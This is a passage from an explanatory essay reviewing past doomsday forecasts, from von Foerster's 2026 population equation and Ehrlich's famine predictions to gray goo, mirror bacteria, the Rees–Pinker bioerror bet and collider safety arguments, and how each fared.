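A board of experts now decides the setting every year, in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board cited fighting involving nuclear powers, a new arms race, and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It also cited climate change,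 AI and "mirror life" (synthetic bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules), which might evade the defences of every living thing.

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether people have acted against the threats. The board that sets the clock is therefore judging leaders' conduct rather than predicting a catastrophe, and it publishes the result to improve that conduct. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War (Associated Press, 2026).

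The clock also does not reflect events that happen quickly. It stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The editors next moved it in 1963, back to twelve minutes, because the superpowers had agreed to limit nuclear tests.

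## Predictions of overpopulation, exhausted resources and climate collapse

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

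### The doomsday equation

In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale, which might help it overcome hunger and disease and so grow faster. In their model the yearly growth rate is roughly proportional to the population. Under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but here each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years. The population *N* in year *t* is:

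*N*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Doomsday is *t*₀, when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Von Foerster and his students fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, and got these values:

- *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- *K* = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009

At the start of 1975, for example, 51.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.990 gives 49.9, and dividing 179 billion by 49.9 gives 3.59 billion people.

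| Start of year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | about 4.0 billion | 1.9% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | about 6.1 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

For decades the equation's forecasts were more accurate than those of most demographers, according to the Israeli science journalist Avi Blizovsky (2026). In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the equation stopped being accurate in about 1993. George Washington University's *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-up papers, includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

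The formula matched growth rates less well than totals. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula required, which put the total above the predicted curve. From about 1975 it grew more slowly than required, but the curve took almost twenty years to catch up. Anyone who compared only the totals during that time would have thought the trend still held, even though by 1990 the population was growing by about 1.8 percent a year and the formula required 2.7 percent.

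The stated margin of five and a half years was also far too narrow, because it allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the model was wrong. In the interactive version of the model on the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100 with *k* at 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Nearly all the growth in the formula comes after the end of the record, in an extrapolation that von Foerster and his students thought was modest because it extended the record by only 4 percent.

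Alexander (2019), in *1960*, offers an explanation for both the fit and the failure. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which allowed the Earth to support still more people. This feedback loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow even though technology kept improving. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers. He credits most of the good ideas in the essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also published, to Paul Christiano, who now warns of an AI takeover.

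### What von Foerster believed

The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before. Von Foerster and his students also rejected the usual fear of famine, because technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations and they had "considerable confidence" that it would do so for three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

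They then proposed a solution, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to halve the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families, and joked that space travel would help only if the travellers were not allowed to return.

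The paper attracted wide attention. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race". MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance that scientists examined the paper carefully for years because its research and mathematics seemed sound.

When the date arrived last month, most commentators took the exact day to be a joke and the worry behind it to be sincere. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). He criticised von Foerster because he "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) objects to a similar criticism that *Science* published this autumn. Rocha had discussed the paper with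 von Foerster, who said he wanted to show that projecting the past forward unchanged was hopeless, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to.

Rocha's account fits the paper's last page, so it would be unfair to say von Foerster flatly predicted the end of the world. But he was wrong about how hard the remedy would be. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). That is almost exactly the change he asked for, and it happened without a worldwide control mechanism.

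There are now about 8.3 billion people. Demographers in dozens of countries have started to worry about too few births, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) reported in August that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion in 2056. These forecasts also extend a trend, and people could respond to a shrinking population in unforeseen ways.

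### Famine and *The Population Bomb*

Unlike von Foerster, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected food to run short. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) begins "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", and forecasts that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Retro Report lists his later, more specific forecasts that 65 million Americans would be among the dead and that England would quite possibly not exist in 2000. In 1970 he warned that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

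Many people shared this fear. In *All About the End of the World*, Short (1969) told readers of Harvard's student newspaper that it was "perfectly evident" the world would end within twenty or thirty years. There were real grounds for fear. A famine in China had killed tens of millions of people less than ten years before Ehrlich's book, and India had needed enormous shipments of American grain after droughts in 1965 and 1966.

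Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people by most estimates, mainly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. That is roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich forecast, and war or bad government contributed to many of the deaths. No famine struck the United States. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person has about a quarter more food.

Farmers achieved much of this with new varieties of wheat and rice. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed a short, disease-resistant wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India bought 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had written that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then India had added more than 150 million people and was growing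 nearly all its own grain.

The dates make it unlikely that Ehrlich's book was a self-defeating warning about food. Borlaug began his work in 1944, and India imported his seed two years before the book came out. But Borlaug shared some of Ehrlich's worry. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he described the new crops as a temporary success that gave people time to slow population growth.

Birth rates fell mainly because parents wanted smaller families and had the means to limit them. Fewer of their children died, girls stayed in school longer, and modern contraceptives became widely available. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, Adair Turner (2025) describes low fertility as a lasting pattern in every prosperous society where women are well educated and free to choose.

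Some governments used force to lower birth rates. India sterilized about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, although births per woman there had fallen by about half in the previous decade. Fear of overpopulation helped to justify both policies, so Ehrlich's side of the argument contributed to harm even though the famine he predicted did not happen.

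### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would solve shortages of raw materials in much the same way as shortages of food. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or switch to something else. In 1980 he offered to bet on this, and Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. Simon predicted that chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would get cheaper over the next decade, and Ehrlich predicted that they would get more expensive (Perry, 2026, *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*).

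The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay him if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the real cost of the metals fell by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

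Simon was also lucky with the timing. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s, and a deep recession soon cut demand. In *Luck or Skill?*, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. These periods overlap, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Still, a single decade of prices was a poor test of the planet's limits.

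Even a win for Ehrlich would have been weak evidence of an approaching collapse. Metal prices soared in the 2000s because China was building cities and factories, while hundreds of millions of people there were escaping poverty. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that included rising temperatures and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than the state of the environment. Both men may have been right, Simon that people would keep living longer and Ehrlich that the air would keep warming.

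### *The Limits to Growth*

Simon's argument relies on prices, which play no part in the best-known model of resource exhaustion. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model, World3, for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople and scholars, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

The World3 model tracks population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources such as metals and fossil fuels. Society invests some of what factories produce in more factories, so industry grows exponentially and uses resources ever faster. Companies take the easiest deposits first. As the stock runs down, they need more machinery to extract each ton, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually machines wear out faster than society replaces them, and industry shrinks. Farms then get less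 fertilizer and hospitals get fewer supplies, so death rates rise. The population keeps growing for a while because many people are still young, which makes the later fall steeper.

In the main simulation, the "standard run", society makes no major change of course and collapses in the first half of this century. Collapse takes that long because the modellers assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year stock lasts about 60 years. Doubling the stock adds only about 16 years, which helps to explain why assuming more resources does not prevent collapse in the model. In a run with twice the resources, industry grows until pollution causes the collapse.

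*The Limits to Growth* (1972) did not forecast that gold would run out by 1981 or oil by 1992, though people often mock it for doing so. Those dates come from a table showing how long known reserves would last if use kept growing and nobody found any more. The same table gives 29 years for gold and 50 for oil if reserves were five times as large. The book's standard run was also consistent with there being no collapse by 2000.

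A more serious objection is that the model leaves out much of what people do about scarcity. In 1973, researchers at the University of Sussex found that the collapse receded if they let technology and the supply of resources improve a little every year, rather than in a single step. The Meadows team replied that technology takes time and costs money, and that growth would eventually overtake it. The result therefore depends on the relative rates of growth and improvement, which the modellers have to assume.

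Several researchers have since compared World3 with real data. The Australian physicist Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, tested four scenarios in 2021. The data best fitted the scenario with doubled resources, in which a steep decline begins around 2040, and one in which rapid technological progress prevents a collapse. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit recent data and again got a collapse, with industry peaking in the 2020s.

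Those matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because population, industry and pollution rise in all the scenarios until about now. Data from that period cannot show which scenario is right, or whether any of them is. Von Foerster's curve also fitted well at first. The test is whether the real trends turn down when the model's do. In Turner's reading of the standard run, industrial output per person should have started to fall around 2015. It dipped in the pandemic year of 2020 but has otherwise kept rising, so the standard run now looks wrong. The version with doubled resources has not yet reached its turning point.

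### Warming and extinction

One prediction in *The Limits to Growth* was close to correct. The book projected about 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and climate scientists were already calculating how much warming it would cause when the book was published.

Projections of global temperature have a good record. In a 2019 study, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements, and found that ten agreed. Each projection combines a forecast of emissions with a calculation of how the climate will respond. When the researchers corrected for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 agreed. The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 paper, for instance, projected about 50 percent too much warming, chiefly because he expected more methane and ozone-damaging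 chemicals than there turned out to be. Governments began to phase out those chemicals under a treaty signed in 1987.

The scientists were better at physics than at predicting emissions. The same problem affected a later scenario, RCP8.5, in which the world burns vastly more coal and warms by more than four degrees Celsius by 2100. Many studies and news reports presented it as "business as usual". Solar power then became about 90 percent cheaper in a decade, and coal use grew far more slowly than in the scenario. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100. The world has already warmed by about 1.4 degrees, so the problem is still serious, though warming is slower than in RCP8.5.

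Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist at the University of Arizona, predicted that climate change would leave no humans on Earth by 2026. Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, said in 2019 that it would kill six billion people this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, has never projected either outcome. It expects deadlier heat, damaged harvests, flooded coasts and the loss of many species. In 2018 it calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. Some campaigners and politicians turned this into a claim that the world had twelve years left.

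McPherson's failed forecast and the panel's good record should therefore be judged separately. But the panel's silence about extinction does not prove that the risk is zero. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst cases, such as warming above three degrees that sets off wars and famines at the same time. They asked for more research on these cases but did not forecast them.

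### Who responds, and how soon

Von Foerster's equation, Ehrlich's famine forecasts and the standard run all extended a trend past the point where people had reasons to change it. Ehrlich accounted for population growth but underestimated how much better seed would increase harvests. Von Foerster's equation left out how many children parents wanted. Such omissions are easy to make because, while a trend lasts, a model without any human response can fit the data as well as one that includes it.

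Assuming that people will always respond in time would be just as careless. An Indian farmer who planted the new wheat got a bigger harvest within months, a mining company that found more copper could sell it, and parents who had two children instead of six had more to spend on each. But someone who burns less coal bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with eight billion people, which is one reason emissions kept rising for decades after scientists gave clear warnings.

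The cod fishery off Newfoundland shows how adaptation can make a collapse worse. As the fish became scarcer, crews used better sonar and larger trawlers to keep their catches high. Government scientists, who relied partly on those catches to estimate how many cod remained, overestimated the number, and ministers hesitated to cut quotas because so many jobs depended on fishing. When Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had fallen to about one percent of its earlier size. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, and more than thirty years later the cod have only partly recovered.

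## Predictions about self-replicating machines, engineered disease and physics experiments

Famine and metal shortages would have developed slowly, so farmers, parents and mining companies had years to respond. A self-copying machine or microbe might leave people only weeks, and a disastrous physics experiment might leave them no time. Scientists have warned of all these dangers since the 1940s, with very different outcomes.

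### Gray goo

The engineer Eric Drexler described the best-known danger of this kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined an "assembler", a machine too small to see that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build copies of itself.

Drexler asked readers to picture one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals and taking a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, to copy itself. If every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles each round and passes 68 billion after 36 rounds, or ten hours. He calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Growing from a ton to the mass of the Earth takes about 72 doublings, or 20 hours.

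He added that the chemicals would run out long before then. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, and at that rate the descendants of a single cell would also outweigh the Earth within two days, but they soon run out of food.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler suggested that tough, self-replicating artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this "gray goo". The machines need not be gray or gooey, but he used the name to emphasize that they could displace all life without being better than it in any way people care about. The idea took up two paragraphs and a note in the book, but the magazine *Omni* brought it to a mass audience the same year.

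Drexler did not say when gray goo would come, but he and others predicted when the assembler would, and all of their dates have passed. In 1995 *Wired* asked five specialists, whose answers ran from 2000 to 2025, with Drexler choosing 2015. Five years later Bill Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years, and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to bring disaster by about 2010.

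The chemist Richard Smalley, who had given *Wired* the earliest date, became the best-known critic of assemblers. He argued in 2001 that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to order. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Cells show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not that anyone could build a version that is tougher than life and eats everything.

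Heat is a separate obstacle. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines converting the living world quickly would give off enough heat that people could detect them. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about four degrees Celsius, they would need about 20 months. That might be long enough to respond if people had some way to destroy the machines.

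In 2004 Drexler said, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'". He and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would have no reason to build free-roaming replicators, because a desktop factory with specialized machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, and could not escape. The same year the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged self-replicating machines too remote to concern regulators. Drexler had withdrawn his fear of an accident, but he still worried that someone might use advanced nanotechnology to make weapons, which a safer factory design would not prevent.

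Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists can move single atoms with a microscope, and in 2017 a group in Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that they could set to produce any of four products, but the molecule cannot copy itself. Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology consists of very fine particles, coatings and computer chips. The forecasters were wrong about when an assembler would arrive, and their predictions about what it would do are untested.

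### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about another self-copying danger, mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial cell with these molecules reversed.

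The scientists feared that immune systems, which identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, would often fail to recognize such a cell. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The group concluded that a shortage of usable food, which also limits ordinary bacteria, probably would not prevent this.

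They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take large investments. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

This warning is stronger than Drexler's in two respects. Bacteria exist and cause disease, so the mechanism is much less speculative than that of an omnivorous machine. Some of the people who gave the warning also knew how to do the work and had reason to want it to continue.

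Other scientists have largely taken the warning seriously. Researchers, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Scientists disagree mostly about whether to restrict research that could lead up to it. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, objects to broad restrictions because these molecules are not alive and could be useful as drugs.

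Research on mirror-image drugs does not require a living mirror cell, so this ban is easier to accept than Joy's proposal to give up whole fields. If everyone complies with the ban, nobody will find out whether the scientists' prediction was right.

### A million casualties by 2020

Cosmologist Martin Rees gave a broader warning in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty", according to *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026). He considered genetic engineering and laboratory accidents potentially worse than nuclear weapons. Even odds over 97 years correspond to a constant risk of about 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, civilization had an 85 percent chance of reaching 2026, so its survival so far is weak evidence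 about whether he was right.

Rees also made a prediction with a much earlier deadline. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that a single case of bioterrorism or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Under the terms, casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings going to charity.

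Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about terrorist groups, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce any rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint article with Pinker, Rees recalled that some colleagues who knew more about biology had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

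Pinker replied that people overestimate disasters they can easily imagine, and that pessimists get credit for being serious while optimists seem complacent. He thought that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong. He also argued that an extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. The known cases were small. A religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 without killing anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and a leak from a Soviet weapons plant in 1979 killed at least 66.

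That list leaves out a possible precedent, the influenza pandemic of 1977. The strain had disappeared twenty years earlier and was almost identical to samples from about 1950, and many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By a common estimate it killed about 700,000 people. If the virologists and the estimate are both right, an error had probably already caused a million casualties, counting people who needed hospital treatment, and Pinker's argument from the record was much weaker than it looked.

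### Who won?

Covid-19 passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the outcome depends on how the virus first reached people. Pinker won if it jumped from an animal in the wild or at a market, and Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred.

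In January 2021 the two men agreed to wait. Most experts favoured an animal origin, but neither man thought the evidence was good enough to settle the bet. According to Ridley, they set a new test in 2022, under which Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had declared a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024.

The test was a poor way to establish the truth, because its list of agencies included China's own and Public Health England, which no longer existed, and several others had never taken a position. Unlike the original bet, it did set a clear deadline for settling a disputed cause. A matching Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with the answer "No".

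Pinker therefore won on the terms they had agreed, although shortly before the deadline he had put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a leak had become more likely. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) conceded that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

The inquiry into the virus's origin is still open. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization found that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had come from animals (WHO, 2025). It kept the laboratory hypothesis open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at its laboratories. The group was divided, and according to Global News, one member resigned and three asked for their names to be removed from the report.

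US officials have instead moved toward the view that COVID came from a laboratory. In January 2025, a few weeks after the bet's deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as established. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, did the same in June 2026 when she released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, has denied wrongdoing. The intelligence agencies issued no new joint conclusion after the release, South Asian Herald reported. In November a retired CIA officer was still disputing the government's reasons for withholding other records (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy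 over COVID origins records*).

Superforecasters, people who have made accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments, have hardly changed their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander won $250,000 in 2026 by betting that two more years of evidence would not lead them to favour a laboratory leak. He admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he was betting at least as much on the fact that decisive evidence rarely turns up several years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

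The dispute over the cause of Covid-19 matters more for judging sceptics than for judging Rees. A forecaster who had given Rees's prediction a 50 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the virus's origin. One who had given it a 1 percent chance would score almost zero if the virus came from an animal and 0.98 if it came from a laboratory. But even a proven leak would only weakly support Rees's fifty-fifty estimate about civilization. Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million people in its first two years, about 0.2 percent of humanity, and no country collapsed because of it.

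### The WMD Commission's five years

In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress and led by two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, warned of an attack within an even shorter period. Its report, *World at Risk*, said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless governments acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one.

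No such attack is known to have happened. In 2013 people sent letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other officials, but the letters injured no one. The gas attack near Damascus that August would count, as with the Lugar Survey, only if terrorists rather than the Syrian state carried it out.

In January 2010 the commission's members gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, so they could hardly argue that decisive action had prevented one. They could more plausibly argue that it had prevented nuclear terrorism, because several countries gave up weapons-grade uranium after a series of summits that began that year.

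A forecast just above 50 percent earns a Brier score of a little over 0.25 when the event does not happen. Five years without the event were about twice as likely under a one percent forecast as under the commission's. That is a poor result for a commission with access to official experts, but it is only one result, and five years is too short a period to learn much about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

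### Setting fire to the air

Some fears about physics have been much easier to settle. In the summer of 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that one might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If an explosion heated the air enough to make nitrogen fuse, the energy might heat the air next to it, and the reaction might spread around the Earth. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had relied on unjustified assumptions.

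Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos report. For the fire to spread, fusion has to produce heat faster than the hot air loses it. Nitrogen is bad at this for two reasons:

- A nitrogen nucleus has seven times the electric charge of a hydrogen nucleus. Two nitrogen nuclei therefore repel each other 7 × 7 = 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance, which makes fusion much harder.
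- In very hot gas, electrons radiate energy away as they pass nuclei. For a given number of nuclei at a given temperature, the loss grows roughly with the cube of their charge, so nitrogen radiates about 7³ = 343 times as much as hydrogen.

Denser air would not change the balance between fusion and this kind of radiation. Both depend on particles meeting, so doubling the density makes each about four times as fast. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the physicists assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. Even at that rate, more energy was lost than gained at every temperature they considered.

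The physicists still said further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their report also came a year after the first explosion, so the scientists at the July 1945 test relied on earlier versions of the calculation. Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

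A popular version of the story puts the risk at three in a million. The writer Pearl Buck published it in 1959 after interviewing Arthur Compton, who had overseen part of the project. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been higher. Bethe rejected this account. The calculation had compared two rates and found that one was always smaller, which does not produce a probability. Countries have since set off more than five hundred nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including one of about 50 megatons, without igniting it.

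### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, raised a similar fear about half a century later. Critics worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which opened in 2000, and then about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which opened in 2008. They feared that a collision would create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself. Rees discussed strangelets in *Our Final Century* and thought that experiments with a possible "doomsday downside" should have public approval, according to Yetman.

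Physicists answered mainly by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. The Geneva collider was designed to collide two protons head-on with a combined energy *W* of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). When a cosmic ray hits a proton that is standing still, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs far more energy to cause an equally violent collision. If a proton has a mass *m* equivalent to 0.00094 TeV, the energy required is about:

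*W*² ÷ 2*m* = 14² ÷ (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 100,000 TeV

Detectors have recorded cosmic rays more than a thousand times as energetic as that. In 2008 a safety group at CERN, which runs the Geneva collider, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the machine's planned programme of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. The Earth has survived such collisions, as have the Moon and the stars.

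The simple version of this argument doesn't account for speed. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in 2008. A white dwarf, the remains of a star like the Sun, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball about the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop a tiny black hole that would fly through a planet. If such black holes could form, last and grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs and destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old. Most physicists also expect such small black holes to evaporate at once, but Giddings and Mangano's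 argument does not depend on this.

One objection to relying on the Earth's own survival is that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if cosmic rays had destroyed most planets. Observations of other stars also avoid this objection, because astronomers could notice if those stars were missing.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how the experts described safety. One analysis of the New York collider had put the risk at no more than about one in 50 million. With six billion people alive, a risk that size is equivalent to an average of 120 deaths, and few regulators would approve an experiment expected to kill that many people. The true risk may well have been zero, but Kent argued that somebody should decide beforehand how low the upper limit must be.

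### A tiny risk from a possibly wrong calculation

A calculation may show that a risk is one in a billion, but the calculation itself may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what this implies in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument for safety is sound, the full probability is:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

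A safety report usually gives only *P*(*X* given *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk.

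Ord and his colleagues point out that an argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a mistake. Scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb because their model left something out. They make such mistakes too often for any single argument to justify a probability as small as one in a billion.

The collider could still have been safe even if a safety argument failed, because the estimated risk would return to what it was without the argument, which may be very low. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, though arguments that share a theory can fail together. The case that black holes from the collider would be harmless rests on both the theory that they evaporate and the survival of white dwarfs, and the second does not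 depend on the first.

Very high estimates have the same weakness. Von Foerster's margin of error for the date of doomsday, for instance, ignored the chance that his formula was wrong. Mueller's tiny estimate of the probability of nuclear terrorism would also be reliable only if the argument behind it were almost certainly sound.

### Where nature has already run the test

Physicists could answer the fears about the atmosphere and colliders because the risks didn't depend on what people would choose to do. The relevant laws are the same in a laboratory and in a star, and collisions like those in colliders had already occurred in nature an enormous number of times. Gray goo and engineered disease are more uncertain, partly because natural events provide a less complete test of them.

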